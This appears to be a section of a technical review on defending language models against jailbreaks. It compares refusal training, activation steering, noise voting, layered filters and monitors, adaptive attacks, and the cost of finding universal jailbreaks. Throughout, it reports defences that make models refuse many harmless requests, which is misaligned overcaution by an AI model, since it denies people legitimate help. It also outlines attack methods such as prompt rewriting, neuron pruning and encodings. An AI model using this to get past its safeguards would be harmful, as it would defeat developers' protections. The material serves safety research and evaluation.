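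Deeper refusal of this kind does not necessarily help against other attacks. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with a penalty on harmful content and was designed partly to stop attackers who write the start of the model's answer. On Gemma 2 2B, it lowered the success rate of ten kinds of reworded prompt only from 41.6% to 35.4%. Removing the refusal direction still produced a score of 0.55, compared with 0.80 before W-DOOR training. The model also refused 9% of harmless requests, up from 2%.

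### Reasoning about safety before answering

Another approach trains a model to work out whether a request is safe before it answers, a method that OpenAI introduced as *deliberative alignment*. A stronger teacher model receives a request together with written safety rules for that kind of request, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A classifier filters the results. The student model then trains on what remains, without seeing the rules, by minimising

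−log p(reasoning, answer | request)

Reinforcement learning may follow.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method with small student models. They attacked two of them with PAIR, in which another model rewrites the prompt after each failure, for up to eight rounds. The attack's success rate fell from 68% on the original model to 18% after training for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 88% to 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. The students came from different families and had different teachers, so size may not explain the difference between them. The original models also had not received the extra safety data, so reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

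The trained models were inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer got safe answers more than half the time. The activations during unsafe answers were also closer to those of the student before training, which suggests that the old behaviour was still there.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one whose activations were least like the original student's. Choosing answers this way reduced attack success by a relative 28% to 35% across three sets of harmful prompts. But it made almost no difference to PAIR, which still succeeded 66% and 18% of the time. Scores also fell by 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge.

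### Steering towards refusal

A developer who controls the machine can defend a model by adding the refusal direction to its activations. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 700 prompts covering seven kinds of attack. The defence stopped all 700, but it also made the model stop answering nearly all the safe questions in XSTest, a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

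AlphaSteer, their alternative, lets the activation itself determine how much to add:

h′ = h + λΔh

The matrix Δ has to make Δh close to zero when the activation h is harmless and close to the refusal vector r when h is harmful. The researchers find the directions in which harmless activations hardly vary from zero, restrict Δ to those directions, and fit it to the harmful activations by least squares.

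In two dimensions, suppose all harmless activations lie along (1, 0). Δ can then multiply r by an activation's second number. A harmless activation of (2, 0) is unchanged, while a harmful one of (3, 1) has all of r added to it. A disguised harmful request at (3, 0.2) gets only a fifth of r, so a prompt that makes a harmful request's activation look harmless should weaken the defence. This is consistent with the results on Llama, where AlphaSteer stopped at least 92% of the prompts in six of the attacks but only 63% of those written in cipher.

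*Conditional steering* instead adds the refusal vector only when the activations are sufficiently similar to those of known harmful prompts. The table compares the defences on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defence | Attack prompts that succeed | Safe questions not answered | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 7.6% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 0% | 96.0% | 65% |
| Conditional steering | 19% | 10.0% | 0% |
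| Circuit Breakers | 16% | 15.2% | 48% |
| AlphaSteer | 8% | 8.8% | 84% |

With conditional steering, the model solved no mathematics problems because the method misclassified them as harmful prompts. This failure would not have shown up on XSTest alone, where the refusal rate rose by only 2.4 points.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, do without a refusal direction. Their software tracks how widely the model spreads its attention while writing, compared with how it read the prompt. When attention stays unusually diffuse, a signal C rises from 0 towards 1, and the software rescales what one layer contributes to the residual stream:

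new output = input + ω · (output − input), with ω = 1 − βC and never below −1

At ω = 1 the layer works normally, at 0 it adds nothing, and at −1 it subtracts what it would normally add. On Llama 3.1 8B, the training raised the share of attack prompts stopped from 38% to 97%, while refusals of harmless requests fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. On Qwen3 8B, the share of attack prompts stopped rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%.

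The calibration seems delicate. The Llama model refused 78% of harmless requests when the comparison with the prompt was removed, and 83% when the gradual build-up of C was removed. Spread-out attention is not in itself a sign of harm, so it isn't obvious why the full method is so selective.

### Why noise can also protect a model

Hase and colleagues use noise to restore refusals, although noise in a model's activations can also break them. Their software makes ten copies of the prompt's input vectors and adds different noise to each. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and the most common prediction is added to the answer. After 20 tokens, the software drops the noisy copies and continues from the original prompt and the answer so far.

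Voting accounts for much of the difference. Suppose each noisy copy independently starts to refuse with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts to comply. A single noisy run fails 20% of the time, but with ten copies, at least six refuse 96.7% of the time. If each copy refuses with probability 0.4, at least six refuse only 16.6% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever response is already more common, so it helps only if the noise damages the attack more than it damages the refusal.

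That is plausible for an optimised string, but less plausible for a persuasive request in ordinary language, because its meaning survives the noise. The type of noise also matters. In the main results, the noise rescales each input vector e to (1 + z/‖e‖)e, where z is a random number. This changes the vector's length but not its direction, unless z < −‖e‖, which reverses it.

On Vicuna 13B, the defence reduced the success of gradient-optimised strings from 94% to 9%, or to 2% with stronger noise. Against PAIR, whose prompts are readable, the stronger noise reduced success from 84% to 30%. With the stronger noise, the model also followed fewer precise instructions, 27.5% instead of 47%. Hase and colleagues tested the defence with attack prompts made for the undefended model, so an attacker who knew about the noise might succeed more often.

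### Needless refusals and lost ability

The most direct side effect to check for is refusal of harmless requests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Deep Refusal, a training method designed to withstand removal of the refusal direction, on Llama 3 8B. The trained model resisted that attack almost completely but refused 48% of harmless XSTest requests, even though its training had included XSTest examples to prevent this.

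Addition by Subtraction lowered the same model's refusals of harmless requests from 5% to 1%. This result probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers trained the model on 150 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and tested it on the other 100. Similar requests from another source would be a harder test.

Reasoning-based training can reduce a model's general ability far more than its tendency to refuse. A student model copies its teacher's style of reasoning, even when the teacher is weaker. Pathmanathan and Huang found that Qwen 2.5 14B lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters. Using a larger teacher mostly avoided this loss, but neither the teacher's size nor its own safety predicted how safe the student would be.

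Estimates of how much the same defence reduces a model's usefulness can also differ. Circuit Breakers left 15.2% of safe questions unanswered in tests by Sheng and colleagues, compared with 4% in tests by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, who used the original method's model and settings. Sheng and colleagues applied it to other models, possibly with poorly suited settings. The loss of 33 points in mathematics may therefore be partly due to poor tuning.

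### From activations to prompts

Prompts and activation changes have overlapping effects on refusal, so training against one might protect against the other. The best test so far is by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, who trained models to withstand the loss of safety neurons, without using jailbreak prompts, and then tested them with ten ways of rewriting 440 unsafe requests. The average attack success rate fell from 42% to 13% on Gemma 2 2B, from 48% to 18% on Llama 3 8B, from 53% to 33% on Llama 3.2 3B, and from 69% to 27% on Qwen3 4B.

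The next table compares defences on Llama 3 8B. The figures for removing the refusal direction and for two neuron-pruning attacks, TwinBreak and NeuroStrike, are the 0-to-1 scores for harmful help.

| Training | Refusal direction removed | Neurons pruned by TwinBreak | Neurons pruned by NeuroStrike | Rewritten prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 48.3% | 5% |
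| Deep Refusal | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 21.8% | 48% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 16.1% | 4% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 17.8% | 1% |

Circuit Breakers did best against the rewritten prompts. It also protected well against TwinBreak, but hardly at all against NeuroStrike, which chooses neurons differently. A model that resists prompts can therefore still be vulnerable to some internal changes. Addition by Subtraction helped against all four attacks, but it includes ordinary DPO training on safety data, which could make prompt attacks less successful without any pruning. The ablation on Gemma tested only TwinBreak, so it can't show how much of the protection against prompts came from spreading refusal across the model.

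Robustness to activation changes has therefore appeared together with robustness to prompts, but nobody has shown that one causes the other. These prompts were also fixed in advance.

### When the attacker adapts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each. Their programs propose a prompt, score the model's response and use the most successful prompts to produce better ones. They used gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also ran a competition with more than 500 people. They allowed attackers a great deal of computation because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how little computation that would take.

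Most of the defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The rate against one defence that used special training rose from 2% to 96%. The lowest rate against any filter was 71%. On a selected set of scenarios, automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, while people broke every scenario. That comparison favours the people, since a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded.

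Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, so the 12 results can't be used to rank the defences. Most of the defences were also meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which text from a third party, such as an email, takes control of a model working for someone else. A defence can fail to stop prompt injection and still help a model refuse harmful requests from its own user.

Circuit Breakers is the most directly relevant case for activation training. Fixed attack prompts succeeded against it about 16% of the time, both in tests by Dashtbani and Dmitrienko and in tests by Sheng and colleagues. An attacking model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded against it on 100% of HarmBench requests. The tests used different requests, but that can hardly account for such a large gap.

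Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only training that searched for the worst disturbance at every step meaningfully protected models, and only against the kinds of disturbance it had searched. By that standard, the random noise in layer-wise patch training and the random weight changes in zeroth-order refinement prepare a model poorly for an attacker who chooses the disturbance.

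The newer repairs have had much milder tests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tripled the number of rounds in TwinBreak, which raised its score on their version of Llama 3 8B from 0.11 to 0.25, far below its 0.81 on the undefended model. This is encouraging, but they only extended the same attack, and they excluded attackers who retrain the model. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, and the main tests of AlphaSteer use seven standard attacks. PAIR adjusts its prompts to a model's answers, so the fall to 18% with reasoning-based training is somewhat stronger evidence, although eight rounds are few compared with what Nasr and colleagues allowed.

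No repair that makes a model robust to activation changes has yet been shown to withstand prompts adapted to that repair. A useful next experiment would be to test such prompts on three versions of one model: the original, one with ordinary DPO safety training, and one trained with its safety neurons switched off. If the third version resisted the attack clearly better than the second, the improvement would be attributable to spreading refusal through the model.

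## How guardrails hold up in deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far tested a model on its own. In a commercial product, a prompt that gets past the model's trained refusals can still fail, because an outer filter or monitor may block the request or the answer.

### What each layer checks

OpenAI describes its safeguards as trained refusals, safety classifiers for the whole system, and offline detection of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passes requests on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) recommends also monitoring the model's written reasoning and its activations.

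| Layer | What it checks | Failed refusals it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The prompt and, ideally, earlier turns | Plainly harmful requests and known attack wording | Disguised requests, and faults inside the model |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's working before it answers | Harmful plans behind an encoded or translated answer | Harm that never appears in the written reasoning |
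| Activation monitor | Activations as the model runs | Requests the model represents as harmful but answers anyway | Requests the model does not represent as harmful |
| Output filter | The finished answer | Harmful text, whatever caused it | Text it cannot decode |
| Offline detection | Records of past use | Repeated attempts, and misuse spread over many conversations | Harm done before anyone reviews the records |

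The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. It computes w · h + b, where h is an activation and w and b are learned from examples, and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. It can still work after a jailbreak because the activations often still contain a signal of harm when the model fails to refuse. OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse with GPT-5.6.

Rounding or steering a model changes h, so this layer may let more harmful requests through if its threshold was chosen for the original model. An output filter that runs as a separate model is probably the most dependable layer against the accidental failures in rounded and steered models, because it reads only the text.

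### Independent and shared failures

Suppose trained refusal misses 10% of harmful requests, an input filter misses 20% and an output filter misses 20%. If the three layers fail independently, 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.4% of the requests get through. Without that assumption, the formula is

P(all miss) = P(refusal misses) · P(input filter misses | refusal misses) · P(output filter misses | both others miss)

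where the vertical bar means "given that". If the same manipulation defeats all three layers, the last two factors can be as high as 1. Then 10% of the requests get through, 25 times as many. The total can't be higher, because refusal still stops the other 90%.

Even a small overlap in what the layers miss makes the independent estimate too low. Suppose 1% of requests use a manipulation that defeats every layer, and the layers fail independently on the rest, with each layer's overall miss rate unchanged. The share that gets through is 0.01 + 0.99 × (9/99) × (19/99)² = 1.3%, more than three times the independent estimate. An attacker who discovers that manipulation can use it for every request, so the 1.3% average doesn't apply to that attacker.

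Guardrail layers can fail together when they have similar gaps in their training. For instance, an unfamiliar encoding may defeat both the model's refusals and a text filter. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks that worked on small open-weight models and then on leading commercial systems. Different models therefore share some weaknesses, and a filter that is itself a language model may have the same ones as the model it protects.

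To measure how much the layers of guardrails overlap, a tester needs to know how each layer performs on requests that got past the others. Outsiders usually see only the final result. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI switched off selected protections and provided model variants with some guardrails removed, so that the testers could test parts of the system separately.

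### Forty times the effort

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. Answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The effort needed to break guardrails varied widely between models. AISI used requests about biological misuse to compare two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

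The comparison covers one test on each of two models, in a domain that developers defend unusually well, so it doesn't show that guardrails in general became 40 times stronger in six months. AISI does not name the models or say whether the same company made both. It also found large differences between companies' recent models, so the gap may partly reflect who built each model.

Progress was much more limited outside biology, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. AISI suggests that biological misuse may be easier to block because filters for it might obstruct fewer harmless uses. Some monitors also cover only one category of harm.

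More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and resources developers put into them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can decode text that a weaker monitor can't.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

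In a July 2026 study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues compared the safeguards of four commercial models. They split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as personas and encodings, and combined these into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester assembled the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

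The researchers tested the attacks in three stages to save money. Each attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of another 24. They tested the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that domain and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
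|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random attacks. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%.

The $58 is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, many of which may be variants of one idea. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. By this method, the cost per domain was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, so the "under $300" figure for Gemini depends on which method is used. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak.

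The choice of method also changes which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for attacks in cyber, which was Grok's weakest domain by the simple average. By the other estimate, cyber was the most expensive to attack of the four domains in which Grok failed. The announcement also states that a $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

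The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would succeed (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). The researchers converted this limit into a minimum expected cost. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised the bound about tenfold without any change in the models, so the bound depends partly on the size of the test.

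The judge's errors made the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. The judge used GPT-5.4 mini to check each answer in three ways. On 600 human-labelled answers, it counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those rates applied throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score 69% (0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023) and would not count as universal.

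The miss rate is probably lower for the strongest jailbreaks, since so many passed on Grok. It is also unlikely to explain the gap between the models, because people checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models and found no successful jailbreaks. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest.

The main limitation is that the attacks did not adapt to the models' answers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test was deliberately not as hard as it could have been. Adaptive attacks have broken most of the published defences tested against them. In February 2026, AISI presented an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The test also covered ordinary chat requests, not agents, and did not measure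 whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### What developers report

SC Media reports that in Anthropic's own tests, automated attacks on cyber tasks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could backtrack when blocked. Anthropic noted that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber use. In about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, participants in a public bounty programme found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks but no universal one.

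Despite these results, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A jailbreak technique also led the US to impose export controls on the model. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique in more than 99% of cases, as Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). This shows a company can repair a hosted product quickly, but we can't use the block rate for one known technique to predict how the classifier will handle new ones.

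OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite Sol's lower refusal rate, FAR.AI's comparison found no universal jailbreaks for it. The two evaluations used different prompts, but the results suggest that Sol's outer safeguards stopped much of what its trained refusal missed.

OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better over long tasks. It bases this claim on its own tests and a programme of internal and external attacks. These results are weaker evidence than a public comparison in which every company's model faces the same attacks.

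In its September 2026 safety document for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and acknowledges that its classifiers still block some harmless uses, though less often than Fable 5's did at launch. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the software developer paddo notes that the cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on a coding benchmark by 5.1 points, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cyber attacks.

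According to paddo, the weaker fallback model wrote the answer in every successful attack in Anthropic's tests. Handing requests over to it kept the stronger model from writing those harmful answers, but did not prevent them altogether. How much this reduces the danger depends on what the weaker model can do.

Anthropic's newest model, released in November 2026, also comes in two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that strong cyber and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Mythos is the same model for approved organisations, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it differs only in having more permissive safeguards. If Fable's safeguards fail, an ordinary customer may therefore gain abilities that Anthropic meant to restrict to those organisations.

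Current models have considerable hacking ability. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. AISI switched the models' safeguards off for this test, so the result doesn't show how easily a customer could get the same help.

### Evidence for a safety claim

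A developer who multiplies the miss rates of several layers to estimate their combined miss rate needs evidence that the layers fail independently. Without that evidence, the only safe upper limit is the miss rate of the best layer, which is 10% in the worked example. That limit applies only to the mix of attacks tested, and a new jailbreak, a longer conversation or a quantized copy of the model could change the rate.

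Claims about guardrails also depend on how failure is defined. "No universal jailbreak" does not rule out jailbreaks that work on one dangerous task, nor does "no critical jailbreak" rule out less severe ones. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale and published a list of the cyber uses its classifiers are and are not meant to block. This makes its claims easier to check, because outsiders can tell whether an answer shows a failed classifier or a use that Anthropic chose to allow.

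A useful claim about how well guardrails hold up would specify the product version, the kinds of harm, and the attackers' skill, access and time. It would also give the false-alarm rate, because a filter can catch more attacks by blocking more requests. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes harmful and harmless requests, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

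### Consequences for buyers

A company that buys access to a model can't rely on a general safety score, because settings and conversation length can change the result. Cisco compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over several turns. With several turns, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.7 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. A model's single-prompt rate is therefore not a reliable lower limit on its multi-turn rate.

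Turning on reasoning reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.8 points. A buyer who turns reasoning off to save money could lose most of that protection. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that tests a system with and without attacks and grades both the same way, which at least shows how far safety falls under attack.

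Buyers should test the guardrails on the product they will use, including any steering, rounding or extra filters. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself also has to supply the safeguards around it. It should also test the system on its ordinary work, since a filter that protects against cyber attacks may interrupt harmless coding.

### Rules that require safeguards

A rule could require companies to have safeguards, or require those safeguards to withstand certain attacks. The first kind of rule would do little to distinguish the four models in FAR.AI's comparison, because all of them refused nearly all the plain requests about chemical weapons and explosives and differed widely only under attack.

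FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard that would require models to withstand a set of known attacks. It suggests that governments could use the standard in public procurement and to decide which models need closer testing. FAR.AI says the standard should be feasible to meet because defences already exist for every class of attack that exposed a weakness in the July comparison. In an earlier update, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it said that many problems its testers find still have no technical solution. Both statements can be true because the July comparison left out adaptive attacks.

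A fixed public test would also encourage developers to train their models against its attacks without making them more robust to others. Regulators could reduce this problem by keeping some attacks secret and changing them regularly. They would also need separate results for each kind of harm. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, unlike the earlier Grok 4.3, but when an expert designed the attacks, it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

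### Open-weight models

Rules about outer layers work poorly for open-weight models, because users can run the models without those layers. AISI adds that developers can't repair copies they no longer host. In the worked example, removing the two filters raises the share of harmful requests that get through from 0.4% to 10%, and removing trained refusal as well leaves no guardrail.

One alternative is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI reports early evidence that leaving some harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning harmful abilities while preserving useful ones. Gleave is very optimistic about this approach in The Cognitive Revolution interview, but AISI says it remains unclear how precise and effective such filtering can be. Filtering may suit biology better than cyber security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

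### Whether raising the cost is enough

Guardrails can be useful even if a determined attacker can break them. Many people who want to misuse a model will lack the skill, money or patience for a jailbreak that takes hours. Failed attempts also give the model's provider time to notice and block the account. Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that universal jailbreaks matter because they allow harmful projects that require many exchanges with a model. Each exchange is another chance for a monitor to catch the misuse.

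AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an *adaptation buffer*, a period in which defenders know about a dangerous ability but few attackers can use it. During that time, for example, software companies could fix weaknesses and governments could prepare for new threats.

One argument against relying on these safeguards is that attackers can switch models. If Claude refuses, they can try a weaker commercial model or an open one. The trends report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in ability. If that gap still holds, even perfect safeguards on closed models would delay access to a dangerous ability by only about four to eight months, unless open models are built without it.

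Attackers can also share the cost of finding a jailbreak. If 1,000 people split $14,000, each pays $14. Sharing a jailbreak makes the company more likely to discover and block it, as Anthropic did with the technique behind the export controls, but one use may be enough to cause serious harm. A well-funded group could afford the full $14,000, and seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert.

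The argument that guardrails are useful because they make misuse take more effort is strongest for hosted products whose developers keep fixing them, and for misuse that takes many exchanges and that weaker models can't help with. If an open model can already do what an attacker needs, a strong guardrail on a commercial product mainly changes which model the attacker uses.
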